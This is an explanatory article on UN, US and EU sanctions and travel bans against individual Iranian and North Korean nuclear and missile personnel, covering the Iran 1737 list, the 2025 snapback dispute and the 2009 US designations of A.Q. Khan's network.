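# Sanctions and travel bans on individual nuclear and missile scientists and officials

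## What it means for a person to be put on a sanctions list

A personal sanction is a penalty that a government or international body places on a named individual without a criminal trial, usually by freezing his property and restricting his travel. Since 2006 the UN Security Council, the United States and the European Union have sanctioned scientists, officials and traders in the nuclear and missile programs of Iran and North Korea. The United States has also sanctioned associates of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose smuggling network sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Lawyers call adding a name to a sanctions list a designation, or listing, and removing one a delisting.

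These penalties grew out of unease about embargoes on whole countries, which harmed entire populations. According to the United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions*, the Security Council has imposed no such embargo since 1994 and lifted the last one, on Iraq, in 2003. Lists of named targets replaced them, and governments acting without the UN now write most of these lists. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, cites a Washington Post count from April 2024 that found 36,918 sanctions in force from the United States, the EU and four other governments combined, and 875 from the UN. The count includes companies, economic sectors and whole countries as well as people, so it gives only a rough sense of proportion.

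### What changes on the day of listing

An asset freeze bans anyone from dealing with a listed person's funds or property, or making funds available to him. He still owns what he had, but he cannot sell or spend it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* began a list of Iranian people and organisations (the 1737 list) and ordered every state to freeze whatever they owned or controlled on its territory, including anything that arrived there later. The order covers "economic resources" as well as money, which includes property such as a flat or a machine tool. *Resolution 1929 (2010)* added more names and extended the freeze to people acting on behalf of those listed or at their direction.

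The UN does not hold these people's accounts, so the duty to freeze property falls on the state where it is located, and in practice on a bank employee whose software has matched a customer's name to the list. Iran and North Korea have the same duty as other UN members, but they employ these people and do not want to stop their salaries.

Banks often go further than the law requires. United Nations University describes firms that refuse all business with a listed person's country because they cannot tell whether a payment might benefit him. If an unlisted Iranian engineer already cannot open an account in Europe, the threat of being listed is weaker because he has less to lose.

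A travel ban obliges states to refuse a listed person entry or transit. Consulates deny him visas, and border police turn him back. A UN travel ban does not require a state to keep out its own nationals, so a listed person can still go home. Exemptions are also possible. For North Korea, the UN sanctions committee decides on requests for them, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024).

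The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the American sanctions list, called the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) List. The usual legal basis for listings related to weapons programs is *Executive Order 13382*, which President George W. Bush signed in June 2005. It blocks a listed person's property in the United States and any property of his that a "United States person" holds elsewhere. That term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. None of them may give the listed person money, goods or services, or accept any from him. The ban includes donations of food, clothing and medicine, which American emergency-powers law would otherwise exempt. The order contains no travel ban; US immigration law determines whether he can get a visa.

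Secondary sanctions extend the reach of the SDN List to people such as a physicist in Tehran who has no dollars or American contacts and would otherwise lose nothing by being listed. They are US penalties on non-Americans who do business with a listed person. A bank in Istanbul has no duty to obey an American executive order, but if it knowingly handles significant payments for the physicist, it risks losing its accounts at American banks, and with them its ability to move dollars. Foreign banks therefore enforce the sanctions to protect themselves. Sabatini and Isard describe the same pressure on a larger scale, with fear of secondary sanctions keeping companies from allied countries out of whole markets.

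In March 2019 the United States listed 13 Iranians connected with the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND), which the US government calls the successor to Iran's pre-2004 nuclear weapons program. In the formal notice, which OFAC (2025) published six years later, each of the 13 entries carries the warning to banks, "Subject to Secondary Sanctions". Most also give a date of birth, and six give a passport number. Banks need these details to distinguish between people with the same name.

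### Who decides, and on what evidence

The UN list binds all member states, and adding a name requires agreement among governments that often disagree. The Security Council can name a person in a resolution, which needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Alternatively, the Council's sanctions committee for the country, on which all fifteen members sit, can add the name by consensus. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* describes the procedure for the 1718 list, the UN's list of North Korean people and organisations. A proposal circulates in writing and passes if no member objects within five working days, but any member can place a hold on it, normally for up to six months. The criteria are broad. A person could be put on the Iranian list for engaging in the country's sensitive nuclear work, being directly associated with it or supporting it. There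 is no fixed standard of proof, and members decide whether to object based on what the proposing government chooses to show them.

A UN listing also has practical effect only in states that accept it. In September 2025 three European governments used snapback, a procedure in resolution 2231, to restore the earlier UN sanctions on Iran, along with the 1737 list. France dates the legal restoration to 27 September 2025. Russia maintains that the matter left the Council's agenda when resolution 2231 expired three weeks later, as Anadolu reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. At that session, on 17 September 2026, Russia and China blocked a new mandate for the experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The Council had never managed to appoint those experts, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring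 of UN sanctions on Iran*. The equivalent panel for North Korea shut down in April 2024 after a Russian veto. A listed Iranian can therefore expect an asset freeze in France but is unlikely to face one in Russia.

The American executive branch can add people to its list without agreement from anyone else. Under the order, the Secretary of State can list any foreigner who has materially contributed to the spread of weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, has tried to, or poses a risk of doing so. The Secretary of the Treasury can list anyone who has supported such activity or a listed party, or who acts on a listed party's behalf. The order's original annex named eight organisations and no individuals, so every person listed under the order was added later in one of these ways.

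The last of those grounds makes it easy to list staff. In the 2019 action, OFAC listed nine of the 13 Iranians for acting on behalf of an organisation under sanctions, and the other four for supporting one. It listed none for personally contributing to a weapon, so it did not have to establish what any of them had designed or built.

OFAC's evidence can be secret. The office says it draws on US agencies, foreign governments, UN expert panels, and press and other open reporting, according to a statement quoted by the Sanctions Association (2017), a professional body for sanctions specialists. The executive order requires no advance notice, on the ground that a person who was warned could move his money instantly. It also creates no rights that he could enforce against the government. American courts hear challenges under other laws, but they defer heavily to OFAC on national security.

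The Council of the European Union decides EU listings, and the member governments must agree unanimously. A listing binds EU states, companies and citizens, and normally combines an asset freeze with a travel ban. The EU copies the UN's names into its own law and adds others that the Security Council never agreed on. Its standard of evidence is the most demanding of the three because judges apply it. The Council has to state its reasons for each name, and the person can ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the listing. Since the Court of Justice's 2013 ruling in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism, EU judges have required at least one of the stated reasons to have a sufficiently solid factual basis.

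### How a name comes off

A person on either of the UN's two weapons lists can request removal through the Focal Point for Delisting, a UN Secretariat office that dates from 2006. The request must explain why the person does not, or no longer does, meet the listing criteria, according to guidance on the North Korean list from the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In July 2024 the Security Council expanded the Focal Point's role, with the change to begin once the Secretary-General had appointed someone to it. Under the new procedure, as Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024) explains, the Focal Point consults the governments concerned and writes a comprehensive report, but may not recommend an outcome. The sanctions committee takes up the request only if a state recommends that it proceed. It then decides in its usual way, so a single member can keep the name on the list. Switzerland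 voted for the change but regretted that a committee would still not have to decide on every request, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024).

People on the UN's list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State have a much better way to seek removal. They can apply to an independent Ombudsperson, whose recommendation the committee can overturn only by consensus. As of July 2024, it had never done so. The Security Council created the office in 2009, when, according to UN records from the time, the committee's chair was warning of a growing number of court cases over its listings. Weapons scientists cannot use the office because some permanent members have opposed extending it to other lists.

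Iranians are in an even worse position. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported resistance to reviving the committee that would have to rule on their requests, and the United States was still trying to get it a chair after the September veto. It is unclear who, if anyone, would decide an Iranian's petition.

To be removed from a US list, the person petitions OFAC, which has taken petitions through an online portal since June 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *US De-listing*. OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* sets out two arguments he can make. The first is that the listing had no basis when it was made, for instance because OFAC had the wrong man or because he had already left the job. The second is that circumstances have changed since, and the guide's examples include resignation from the relevant post. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*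 gives death as a further ground.

A listed person can ask for the record behind his listing, though the National Law Review's *Getting Off the SDN List* says OFAC may black out the classified parts. OFAC can refuse to meet him before it finishes its review, but it must send him a written decision, under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces as *Procedures governing delisting from the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List*. If OFAC refuses to remove him, he can apply again with new arguments or evidence. The Sanctions Association says removal is hard to obtain and can take a very long time.

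Resigning matters a good deal here because it is the only step in this procedure that a guilty person can take himself, but it only helps those who are free to resign. A missile engineer in Pyongyang probably isn't, and an Iranian who quits a military research institute may have more to fear from his employer than from the US Treasury.

### What a listing is for

United Nations University distinguishes three purposes of sanctions: to coerce the target into changing his behaviour, to constrain what he can do, and to signal to him and to others that someone has broken an international norm. OFAC leans towards coercion when it describes its "ultimate goal" as encouraging changes in behaviour. For one scientist, coercion would mean that he quits, and constraint would mean that he can no longer buy parts or meet suppliers abroad, while signalling would not require him to change anything he does.

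Penalties on individuals are also meant to deter people who are not yet on any list, and this is probably their most important purpose. The British government put deterrence first in the title of its 2024 sanctions strategy, *Deter, Disrupt and Demonstrate*. By the time a foreign government can name a warhead designer, he has usually done much of the work, and the program can keep him on or train a successor. Graduates who might take such a job and traders who might fill the next order can still choose not to. Deterrence has different requirements from coercion, which depends on the listed person believing that he can get off the list if he stops. To be deterred, a graduate needs to know that the list exists, think it likely that he or she would end up on it, and be free to work elsewhere. Researchers have estimated how often UN sanctions coerce, constrain or signal successfully, but deterrence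 is hard to measure because people who quietly turn down a job leave very little evidence.

Whatever its purpose, a listing deprives a person only of what he has or wants abroad, and only where other states enforce it. Two invented examples show how much the effect can vary.

A listing has little immediate effect on an official who runs a workshop in a missile plant, earns a ministry salary in local currency, has his flat and savings at home, and last used a passport fifteen years ago. He has no foreign assets to freeze, and the travel ban closes borders he had no plans to cross. His colleagues may even congratulate him. The listing begins to hinder him only if his wants change, for example because his daughter wins a place at a university in Europe or he needs an operation that local hospitals cannot perform.

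The trader buys valves and carbon fibre for the same plant. He has a bank account in Frankfurt and another in Dubai, and he meets his suppliers in person. If the UN or the EU lists him, the Frankfurt bank must freeze his money that day. If only the United States lists him, neither bank is legally required to act, but both do business in dollars and will probably close his accounts within weeks. His suppliers also have reason to drop him, because the US Treasury can list them for supporting him. He can try to keep trading through a cousin's company, but this will be slower, he will have to pay commissions, and the cousin could be listed too.

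The same penalty ruins the trader's business but leaves the official's life unchanged, even though the official may well be more important to building the missile. A young engineer deciding whether to join the plant will look at what happened to the official, because he would have a similar career. A listing could still prevent him from studying or publishing abroad if he hopes to do so, but he has little to lose by joining if he expects to spend his life at home.

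## The UN list of Iranian nuclear and missile personnel, 2006 to 2026

The 1737 list names 43 people, the last two added in April 2012. The UN Security Council began it because Iran would not stop enriching uranium, a process that produces reactor fuel at low concentrations and bomb material at high ones. In July 2006, *Resolution 1696 (2006)* gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment. Iran did not, and the Council started naming people that December.

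### Four resolutions, 43 names

The names on the list come from four resolutions and one sanctions committee decision, according to the UN Security Council's *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025).

| Decision | Date | People added | Who they were | Rule on travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 12 | Seven from the nuclear program, four from the missile program, one from both | States should "exercise vigilance" and must report visits |
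| Resolution 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15 | Eight from the nuclear and missile programs, seven Revolutionary Guard commanders | States should exercise "vigilance and restraint" and must report visits |
| Resolution 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 13 | Mostly nuclear engineers and site managers | States must keep out five people already on the list; the 2007 rule covers the rest |
| Resolution 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 1 | The head of a nuclear research center in Esfahan | States must keep out everyone on the list |
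| Committee decision | 18 April 2012 | 2 | Revolutionary Guard members who had helped to export arms | As in 2010 |

The first twelve people on the list were mostly managers. They included the vice president for research at the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the state body that runs the nuclear program, and the man in charge of making valves for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Those from the missile program included the head of the Aerospace Industries Organization and the officials who ran its finances and foreign trade. The twelfth man commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army.

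In 2007 the Council added two defence ministry scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, along with the heads of three missile companies and the chairman of the bank that served them. It also added seven Guard commanders, giving no reason beyond their posts. They included Qasem Soleimani, head of the Qods Force, the Guards' foreign operations arm.

The 2008 list included more junior people. Haleh Bakhtiar's entry cites only involvement in producing magnesium at a 99.9% concentration. Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, who helped to manage production at a uranium conversion plant, was 30. By 2010 the Council had largely turned from people to companies. Resolution 1929 named 41 new targets, including one scientist, according to a UN account reproduced on the tracking website Iran Watch. The Council had also become more divided, with Brazil and Turkey voting against Resolution 1929, whereas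 Resolution 1803 had passed in 2008 with 14 votes in favour and one abstention.

The asset freeze was binding from the start. In 2006 the Council wrote that it "Decides that all States shall freeze" the property of the people it named. States could release money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and lawyers' fees if they notified the committee and the committee did not object within five working days.

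The travel measure was much weaker at first. The Council called upon "all States to exercise vigilance" about visits by people in the program, which in UN language is a request. States were required only to "notify the Committee" when a listed person arrived, so a government could admit him as long as it reported the visit. The 2007 resolution added the word "restraint". In 2008 the Council ordered states to "take the necessary measures to prevent" entry or transit, but only for five men, all managers in the nuclear program. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, called this a slight strengthening. Neither Abbasi-Davani nor Fakhrizadeh was among the five, so both could lawfully enter any country willing to admit them until June 2010, when the Council extended the ban to the whole list.

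Even then, listed people could travel for work on light-water reactors, the type Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr, and the committee could allow trips for humanitarian or religious reasons. The resolutions also asked states to respect the legal immunities of people attending the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate in Vienna.

A border officer might have had trouble applying the ban in any case. In the current version of the list, 15 of the 43 entries give neither a date of birth nor a passport number. Three of the five men the Council singled out in 2008 are among those 15. The two Qods Force members added in 2012 are listed with the same two passport numbers, in opposite order.

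Resolution 1737 also asked states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians, including those not on the list, in subjects useful to the nuclear and missile programs. A young physicist could therefore lose a place at a foreign university whether or not he ever worked on a weapon. This may have kept some knowledge out of Iran, but it weakened the list as a deterrent, because he could face one of the main penalties for joining the programs even if he stayed out of them.

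### What Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh did next

Abbasi-Davani was 48 when the Council listed him. His entry describes him as a senior defence ministry scientist with links to the Institute of Applied Physics who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh, but does not specify what he worked on.

Much fuller evidence emerged after Israel took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, uses that archive to describe his career. In 2000 he sat on the top technical committee of the Amad Plan, Iran's secret effort to build a nuclear weapon, and submitted a proposal for choosing an underground test site. One of his main tasks was the neutron initiator, a small device at the center of a bomb that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. When Iran's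 leaders ordered the project cut back in 2003, he urged his colleagues to separate "overt" work from "covert" work. The overt part could continue at universities, where it would also train people whom the covert part might later need. The Council's published reasons for listing him gave little idea of his importance.

The EU listed Abbasi-Davani within a month of the UN. The United States waited until December 2012, according to Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani*. His career in Iran continued to advance. In 2007, the year of his UN listing, he won a national award for exemplary professors. He taught at universities tied to the Revolutionary Guards, supervised graduate students and published more than 40 papers. In 2011, after he narrowly survived an assassination attempt, Iran made him head of the AEOI, which was also under UN sanctions as the first organisation on the list. He held the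 post until 2013, later sat in parliament and also ran for president.

Not long before an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025, he said on Iranian television that the country could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked. He was still under American and European sanctions at the time.

The listing did not stop Iran from promoting him. This does not show that the listing helped him, because Iran had other reasons to promote an experienced physicist who had just survived an attempt on his life. After 18 years of sanctions, he was still offering to do the work for which the Council had listed him. Neither account of his life mentions a frozen bank account. If he lost something he valued abroad, such as a conference or a collaboration, the loss did not change his mind.

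Fakhrizadeh had led the Amad Plan. The IAEA had asked to interview him before the Council listed him, but Iran refused. In 2011 he founded SPND, which the US government regards as Amad's successor, and he ran it until his assassination in November 2020. His UN entry includes the refused interview but not his roles in Amad or SPND, and SPND is not on the UN list. The committee last amended his entry in December 2014, and it still lists him as a senior scientist and the former head of a physics research center.

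Other entries record promotions. The head of the Aerospace Industries Organization served as deputy defence minister in 2009 and 2010, three years after his listing. Mohammad Eslami, who ran a defence research institute when the Council listed him in 2008, was also a deputy defence minister in 2012 and 2013. The rector of the defence university became a deputy science minister. Mohajerani, the young production manager, obtained a diplomatic passport in June 2014. Because these officials were successful, their careers can't show whether some lesser-known engineer turned down a job for fear of being listed. Such an engineer would have seen, though, that people above him were promoted after they were listed.

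The list also omitted most of the weapons scientists. After the June 2025 war, the Israeli military named eleven senior scientists it had killed. The Institute for Science and International Security identified nine of them as veterans of Amad and linked all eleven to SPND. Of the eleven, only Abbasi-Davani had ever been on the UN list. The Council had mainly named people who ran known facilities, held public posts or commanded troops, so a physicist doing secret work and using a university title as cover had a fair chance of staying off the list.

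### How the names became part of a bargain

From the start, removal from the list depended mainly on the Iranian government. In resolution 1737, the Council promised to suspend its measures if Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them once Iran had met all its obligations. A listed engineer could petition for his own removal, but the Council's main offer was to the government that employed him, which could regain his freedom to travel through negotiation.

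Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions, which came in stages. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. When the deal took effect in January 2016, the UN removed 20 of the 43 people and the AEOI from its list. The 20 included all five men from the 2008 travel ban, and nearly all had run or worked in the declared nuclear program. None had to resign or promise anything, because their government had made the concession.

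The other 23 people stayed on the list. They were missile managers, Guard commanders and defence ministry personnel, including Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh. Their UN listings lapsed on 18 October 2023, when resolution 2231 ended the remaining personal sanctions. By then the United States had left the deal and Iran had resumed activities that the deal prohibited, but the timetable did not depend on Iran's conduct unless another party formally complained. The EU and Britain kept their own sanctions on these people.

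Britain, France and Germany made that complaint on 28 August 2025. Under the procedure they used, called snapback, the old resolutions return 30 days after a party to the deal reports "significant non-performance", unless the Council votes to keep the relief. A permanent member can veto a resolution to keep the relief but cannot veto the return of sanctions. The vote to keep the relief failed on 19 September, with only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, according to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

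The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran had made workable proposals of its own and blamed the United States for blocking them. Davenport reports no terms from either side that required anything of the people on the list.

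The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (28 September in Europe). Iran International's *UN says reinstated Iran sanctions target 43 individuals, 78 entities* (2025) quotes a note in which the UN spokesperson said the old resolutions apply again as they did before July 2015. The list again had all 43 people, including the 20 who had been off it for almost ten years.

### The dead on the restored list

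At least five of the 43 were dead. Abbasi-Davani had died three months earlier and Fakhrizadeh almost five years earlier. An American drone strike had killed Soleimani in January 2020, though his entry still lists him as commander of the Qods Force. Mohammad Hejazi, another of the 2007 Guard commanders, died in 2021, and an Israeli strike in Damascus killed a third, Mohammad Reza Zahedi, in 2024. Britain published all five names again on 1 October in *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025), which describes the 121 restored listings as targeting those involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programs.

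The mundane explanation is that snapback restores whole resolutions, including the names in them. Its designers made it automatic so that no permanent member could interfere, and checking each name would have reopened an argument that the procedure was meant to avoid. An asset freeze can also be useful after a man dies, because it can keep his foreign property from passing to his heirs or to a front company he used. There is no sign in the published records that anyone had such property in mind.

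Sanctions cannot coerce or deter dead men, so these entries only make sense as part of a measure against the Iranian state. The governments involved described the measure similarly. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the return of sanctions sent "a clear message" that Iran would be held to account. A year later, the French ambassador to the UN called the sanctions a crucial instrument for encouraging Iran to return to its nuclear obligations, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

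The automatic procedure also affected the living, because nobody asked what the 20 people removed in 2016 had done since. An engineer who had left centrifuge work for a civilian job returned to the list along with a colleague who had stayed. If the aim had been to persuade individuals to leave the program, this was a poor way to do it, because it showed them that leaving made no difference.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions are back

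Iran, Russia and China consider the restoration void. Araghchi wrote to his foreign counterparts on 28 September 2025, urging them to reject the revival of "terminated resolutions" and to keep the measures out of their national laws. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said there had been no snapback and would be none.

They argue that the three European governments had no right to complain, because those governments had failed to deliver the deal's economic benefits after the American withdrawal and had not exhausted its procedure for settling disputes. Russia also argues that the matter left the Council's agenda when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. In a joint statement in March 2026, Russia and China repeated that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the sanctions committee or its expert panel, as quoted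 in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*.

Britain, France and Germany reply that they followed resolution 2231 exactly and completed the process three weeks before the expiry date. The Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains their view that only the parts of the resolution that suspended the old sanctions have expired, so the sanctions still apply. France adds that the UN Secretary-General acknowledged the restoration of the sanctions. His staff did put the names back on the UN's consolidated list.

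The text of Resolution 2231 appears to favor the European case. It lets a party to the deal start the snapback process by reporting what it "believes" to be significant non-performance, and it does not require the Council to decide whether that belief is correct. Who counts as a party has been disputed, though. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, nearly the whole Council, including Britain and France, rejected the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The three European governments never left the deal. It is less clear whether poor performance of their own commitments should have deprived them of the right to trigger snapback, and no court has ruled on it.

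### The committee, the panel and the states that enforce the list

Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts to help enforce the sanctions. Security Council Report (2025) had noted that same month that China and Russia might obstruct both the panel and the committee, even if the sanctions remained legally binding.

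Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the appointments needed consensus, so it still had no members when the September 2026 vetoes ended its mandate. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the two countries wanted to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. In an editorial setting out US policy, VOA, the American state broadcaster, accused Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by buying Iranian ballistic missiles and by supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026. Without a panel, the UN had no body to investigate either charge.

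The committee has no fixed term, so it still formally exists. Disputes over it kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its committees for 2026. In March the United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, acted as chair and drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days. On 9 June Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on the subject but were outvoted 11 to 2, according to the United Nations. The American delegate complained that two members were still blocking the report. The committee works by consensus, so the Council vote did not get the report approved.

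After the September veto, the United States said it would concentrate on finding a chair and updating the listings, Anadolu reported. An update would presumably start with the listed people who have died. France said it would study other ways to ensure enforcement. One model is the group of governments that took over the monitoring of North Korea after Russia closed the panel that had done it, but such a group can only investigate and publish, not add names to the UN list or remove them.

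Enforcement is therefore up to each state. The EU restored the UN names on 29 September 2025, along with a broader set of its own, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Britain did much the same, and Switzerland restored the UN names but not the extra measures it had copied from the EU. This changed little in Europe for the military and missile personnel, whose assets had stayed frozen there. It mattered more for the nuclear managers who had been free of sanctions since 2016.

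Pakistan voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief in September 2025 and abstained in the vote on the expert panel a year later. Yet an order by the Government of Pakistan (2025) gives the restored sanctions "full force and effect" in the country and lists all 43 people in an annex. Pakistani banks evidently apply the list even though the government has not sided against Iran at the UN.

Russia and China treat the list as void, and they may be the foreign countries that matter most to many Iranian weapons scientists. At least three of the eleven scientists Israel named after the 2025 war had earned doctorates in Russia. The UN ban does not stop a physicist with that background from visiting his old university there.

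## The US designations of A.Q. Khan and his associates in 2009

On 12 January 2009, the United States imposed sanctions on A.Q. Khan, twelve of his associates and three companies, about five years after the network had been shut down. The associates were mostly private businessmen with companies, bank accounts and suppliers in several countries. Sanctions ought to have hurt them far more than the people on the UN's Iranian list, most of whom worked for a government that kept employing and promoting them.

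### What the network sold and how it came apart

Khan built his network in the 1970s and 1980s to buy uranium enrichment technology for Pakistan's bomb, according to Arms Control Today's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest*. He later used it to sell the same technology to other countries.

American officials summarised those sales in the State Department cable *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a secret message to embassies that later leaked. Iran dealt with the network from 1987 to 1999. It obtained designs and parts for the P-1, an early Pakistani centrifuge, and designs for the more advanced P-2. It also received instructions for casting enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, a step the IAEA linked to making nuclear weapons. Libya bought centrifuges and designs for a nuclear weapon. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president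 when the network collapsed. In 2009 American officials still did not know whether there had been other customers.

Khan's network collapsed within a few months. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. That December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programs, and it then told American officials about its dealings with Khan. The United States removed the network's equipment from Libya in 2004. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf immediately pardoned him but put him under house arrest, according to Export Law Blog, a site about American trade controls.

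### Sixteen names under four laws

The 13 people came from seven countries. Khan, Muhammad Farooq and Muhammad Nasim ud Din were Pakistani. The others were two Turks (Selim Alguadis and Kursad Zafer Cire), two Germans (Gotthard Lerch and Gerhard Wisser), two Britons (Peter and Paul Griffin), two Malaysians (Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain), the Swiss engineer Daniel Geiges and the Sri Lankan middleman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir. Two of the companies were Turkish, and the third, Tradefin Engineering, was South African.

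The formal notice, the State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), cites four legal authorities, each with its own set of targets.

| Legal authority | Who was named | What it took away |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act | Ten people (all but Geiges, Lerch and Wisser) and the two Turkish companies | Contracts with the US government |
| Export-Import Bank Act | All 13 people and the two Turkish companies | Loans, guarantees and insurance from a US government bank that supports American exports |
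| Executive Order 12938 | All 13 people and all three companies | For two years, US government contracts and aid, and the right to sell goods or services into the United States |
| Executive Order 13382 | Ten people (all but bin Rukiban, ud Din and Zain) and no companies | Use of any property under US jurisdiction, and business with Americans |

The first three penalties mattered only to someone who traded with the United States or wanted its government's help. An exporter in Istanbul might have lost some sales, but the ban on selling goods to the US government had little practical effect on Khan, who was under house arrest in Islamabad.

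Of the four measures, only the asset freeze under Executive Order 13382 resembled the penalties the UN had imposed on Iranians. The freeze did not apply to three of the people in the action, although Arms Control Today described it as covering everyone. The State Department did not identify any property it expected to freeze. None of the measures included a travel ban.

The network's money may also have been hard for American officials to reach. Peter Griffin has said that Tahir once asked him to transfer 25,000 Swiss francs to Lerch and later paid him back, according to Export Law Blog, which drew on reporting by the journalist Steve Coll. A payment like that, made in a foreign currency between people living outside the United States, would have given American officials little to freeze.

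Foreign banks could still have made the listing damaging by closing accounts on their own initiative, but they had less reason to do so in 2009 than they would later. The entries in OFAC's *Nonproliferation (NPWMD) designations & additional WMD Import ban listings* (2009) contain no warning about secondary sanctions, but OFAC had added one to Tahir's entry by the time it removed him from the SDN List six years later.

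The identifying details were also poor. The entries for four of the ten people added to the SDN List gave passports that had already expired, one of them in 1999. OFAC listed Alguadis as a British national with a Turkish passport number, while the State Department described him as Turkish. OFAC published a name and a country but no date of birth for ud Din, bin Rukiban and Zain, who faced only the trade and contract penalties.

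The State Department did not explain why some people faced more penalties than others, and its cable told diplomats to say that they could not comment on individual decisions. The reason may lie in the wording of the two statutes. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act applies to people who contributed to a weapons effort by exporting goods or technology, while the Export-Import Bank Act also applies to those who knowingly helped. The evidence against Lerch, Geiges and Wisser may have shown that they helped, but not that they had exported anything themselves. Geiges, for example, told Coll that an order for pipework and autoclaves for enrichment plants had come to him through Wisser, his boss.

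### Why the sanctions came so late

By January 2009, other measures had already largely disrupted the network. The seizure on the BBC China deprived it of a cargo. Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program removed a major customer and gave investigators equipment and a buyer's account of the trade. Pakistan had confined Khan. Malaysia held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008, a South African court gave Wisser and Geiges suspended sentences, and a German court convicted Lerch in October 2008.

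The US government said in the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) that it believed that the network was "no longer operating" and that many of Khan's associates were in custody, on trial or already convicted. It told embassies to make clear that the sanctions did not reflect any recent activity.

Officials expected reporters to ask why this had taken four years. They planned to answer that the case was complex, that evidence had kept arriving as other countries finished their investigations and trials, and that the department wanted to sanction the whole group at once. This explanation is plausible for some of the lesser-known names but less convincing for Khan, who had confessed on national television. Export Law Blog called the long delay in sanctioning him surprising.

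President Bush's approaching departure probably mattered too, as he had eight days left in office. According to Arms Control Today's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions*, the Khan measures were among the last of nearly 300 penalties his administration imposed over weapons proliferation.

The law may also have left the department little choice. Both statutes require penalties once officials find that a person meets the criteria, and neither exempts someone who has since stopped, at least as the department described them to its embassies. In a second cable, the State Department told diplomats in Islamabad to present the sanctions to Pakistani officials as a matter of American law and the result of a long investigation. If officials saw the sanctions that way, they would have imposed the penalties under the two statutes whether or not anyone expected them to work. This does not explain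 the asset freeze, which was discretionary.

### Prevention, warning and blame

The department said in its announcement that the sanctions were meant to help prevent these people from returning to the trade and to warn others who might enter it. It also wanted to show that it was committed to using every tool it had.

The designations were also preventive. In guidance to embassies, officials worried that members of the network might resume selling on their own "once they are released from jail". The fear was reasonable because Lerch and Tahir were already free and still knew which workshops could make centrifuge parts. The designations gave any supplier or bank that checked the SDN List a reason to turn them away.

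It is hard to credit the sanctions with more than that. The network was already inactive before January 2009, so its inactivity afterwards does not show that the sanctions worked. The officials who wrote the guidance also asked other governments to keep watching these people closely, so they were not relying on sanctions alone. Police surveillance in Malaysia or Germany could detect a meeting with a buyer, while an American asset freeze could at best make the resulting payment harder.

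The designations were similarly weak as a warning to others. A trader considering a sale of centrifuge parts in 2009 could already have learned from the Khan case that a navy might stop his ship, that his customer might hand over his invoices and that he might spend years in custody. The designations added the risk of an American asset freeze five years later. This made the overall penalty slightly worse, but it was unlikely to deter a trader who was not afraid of prison.

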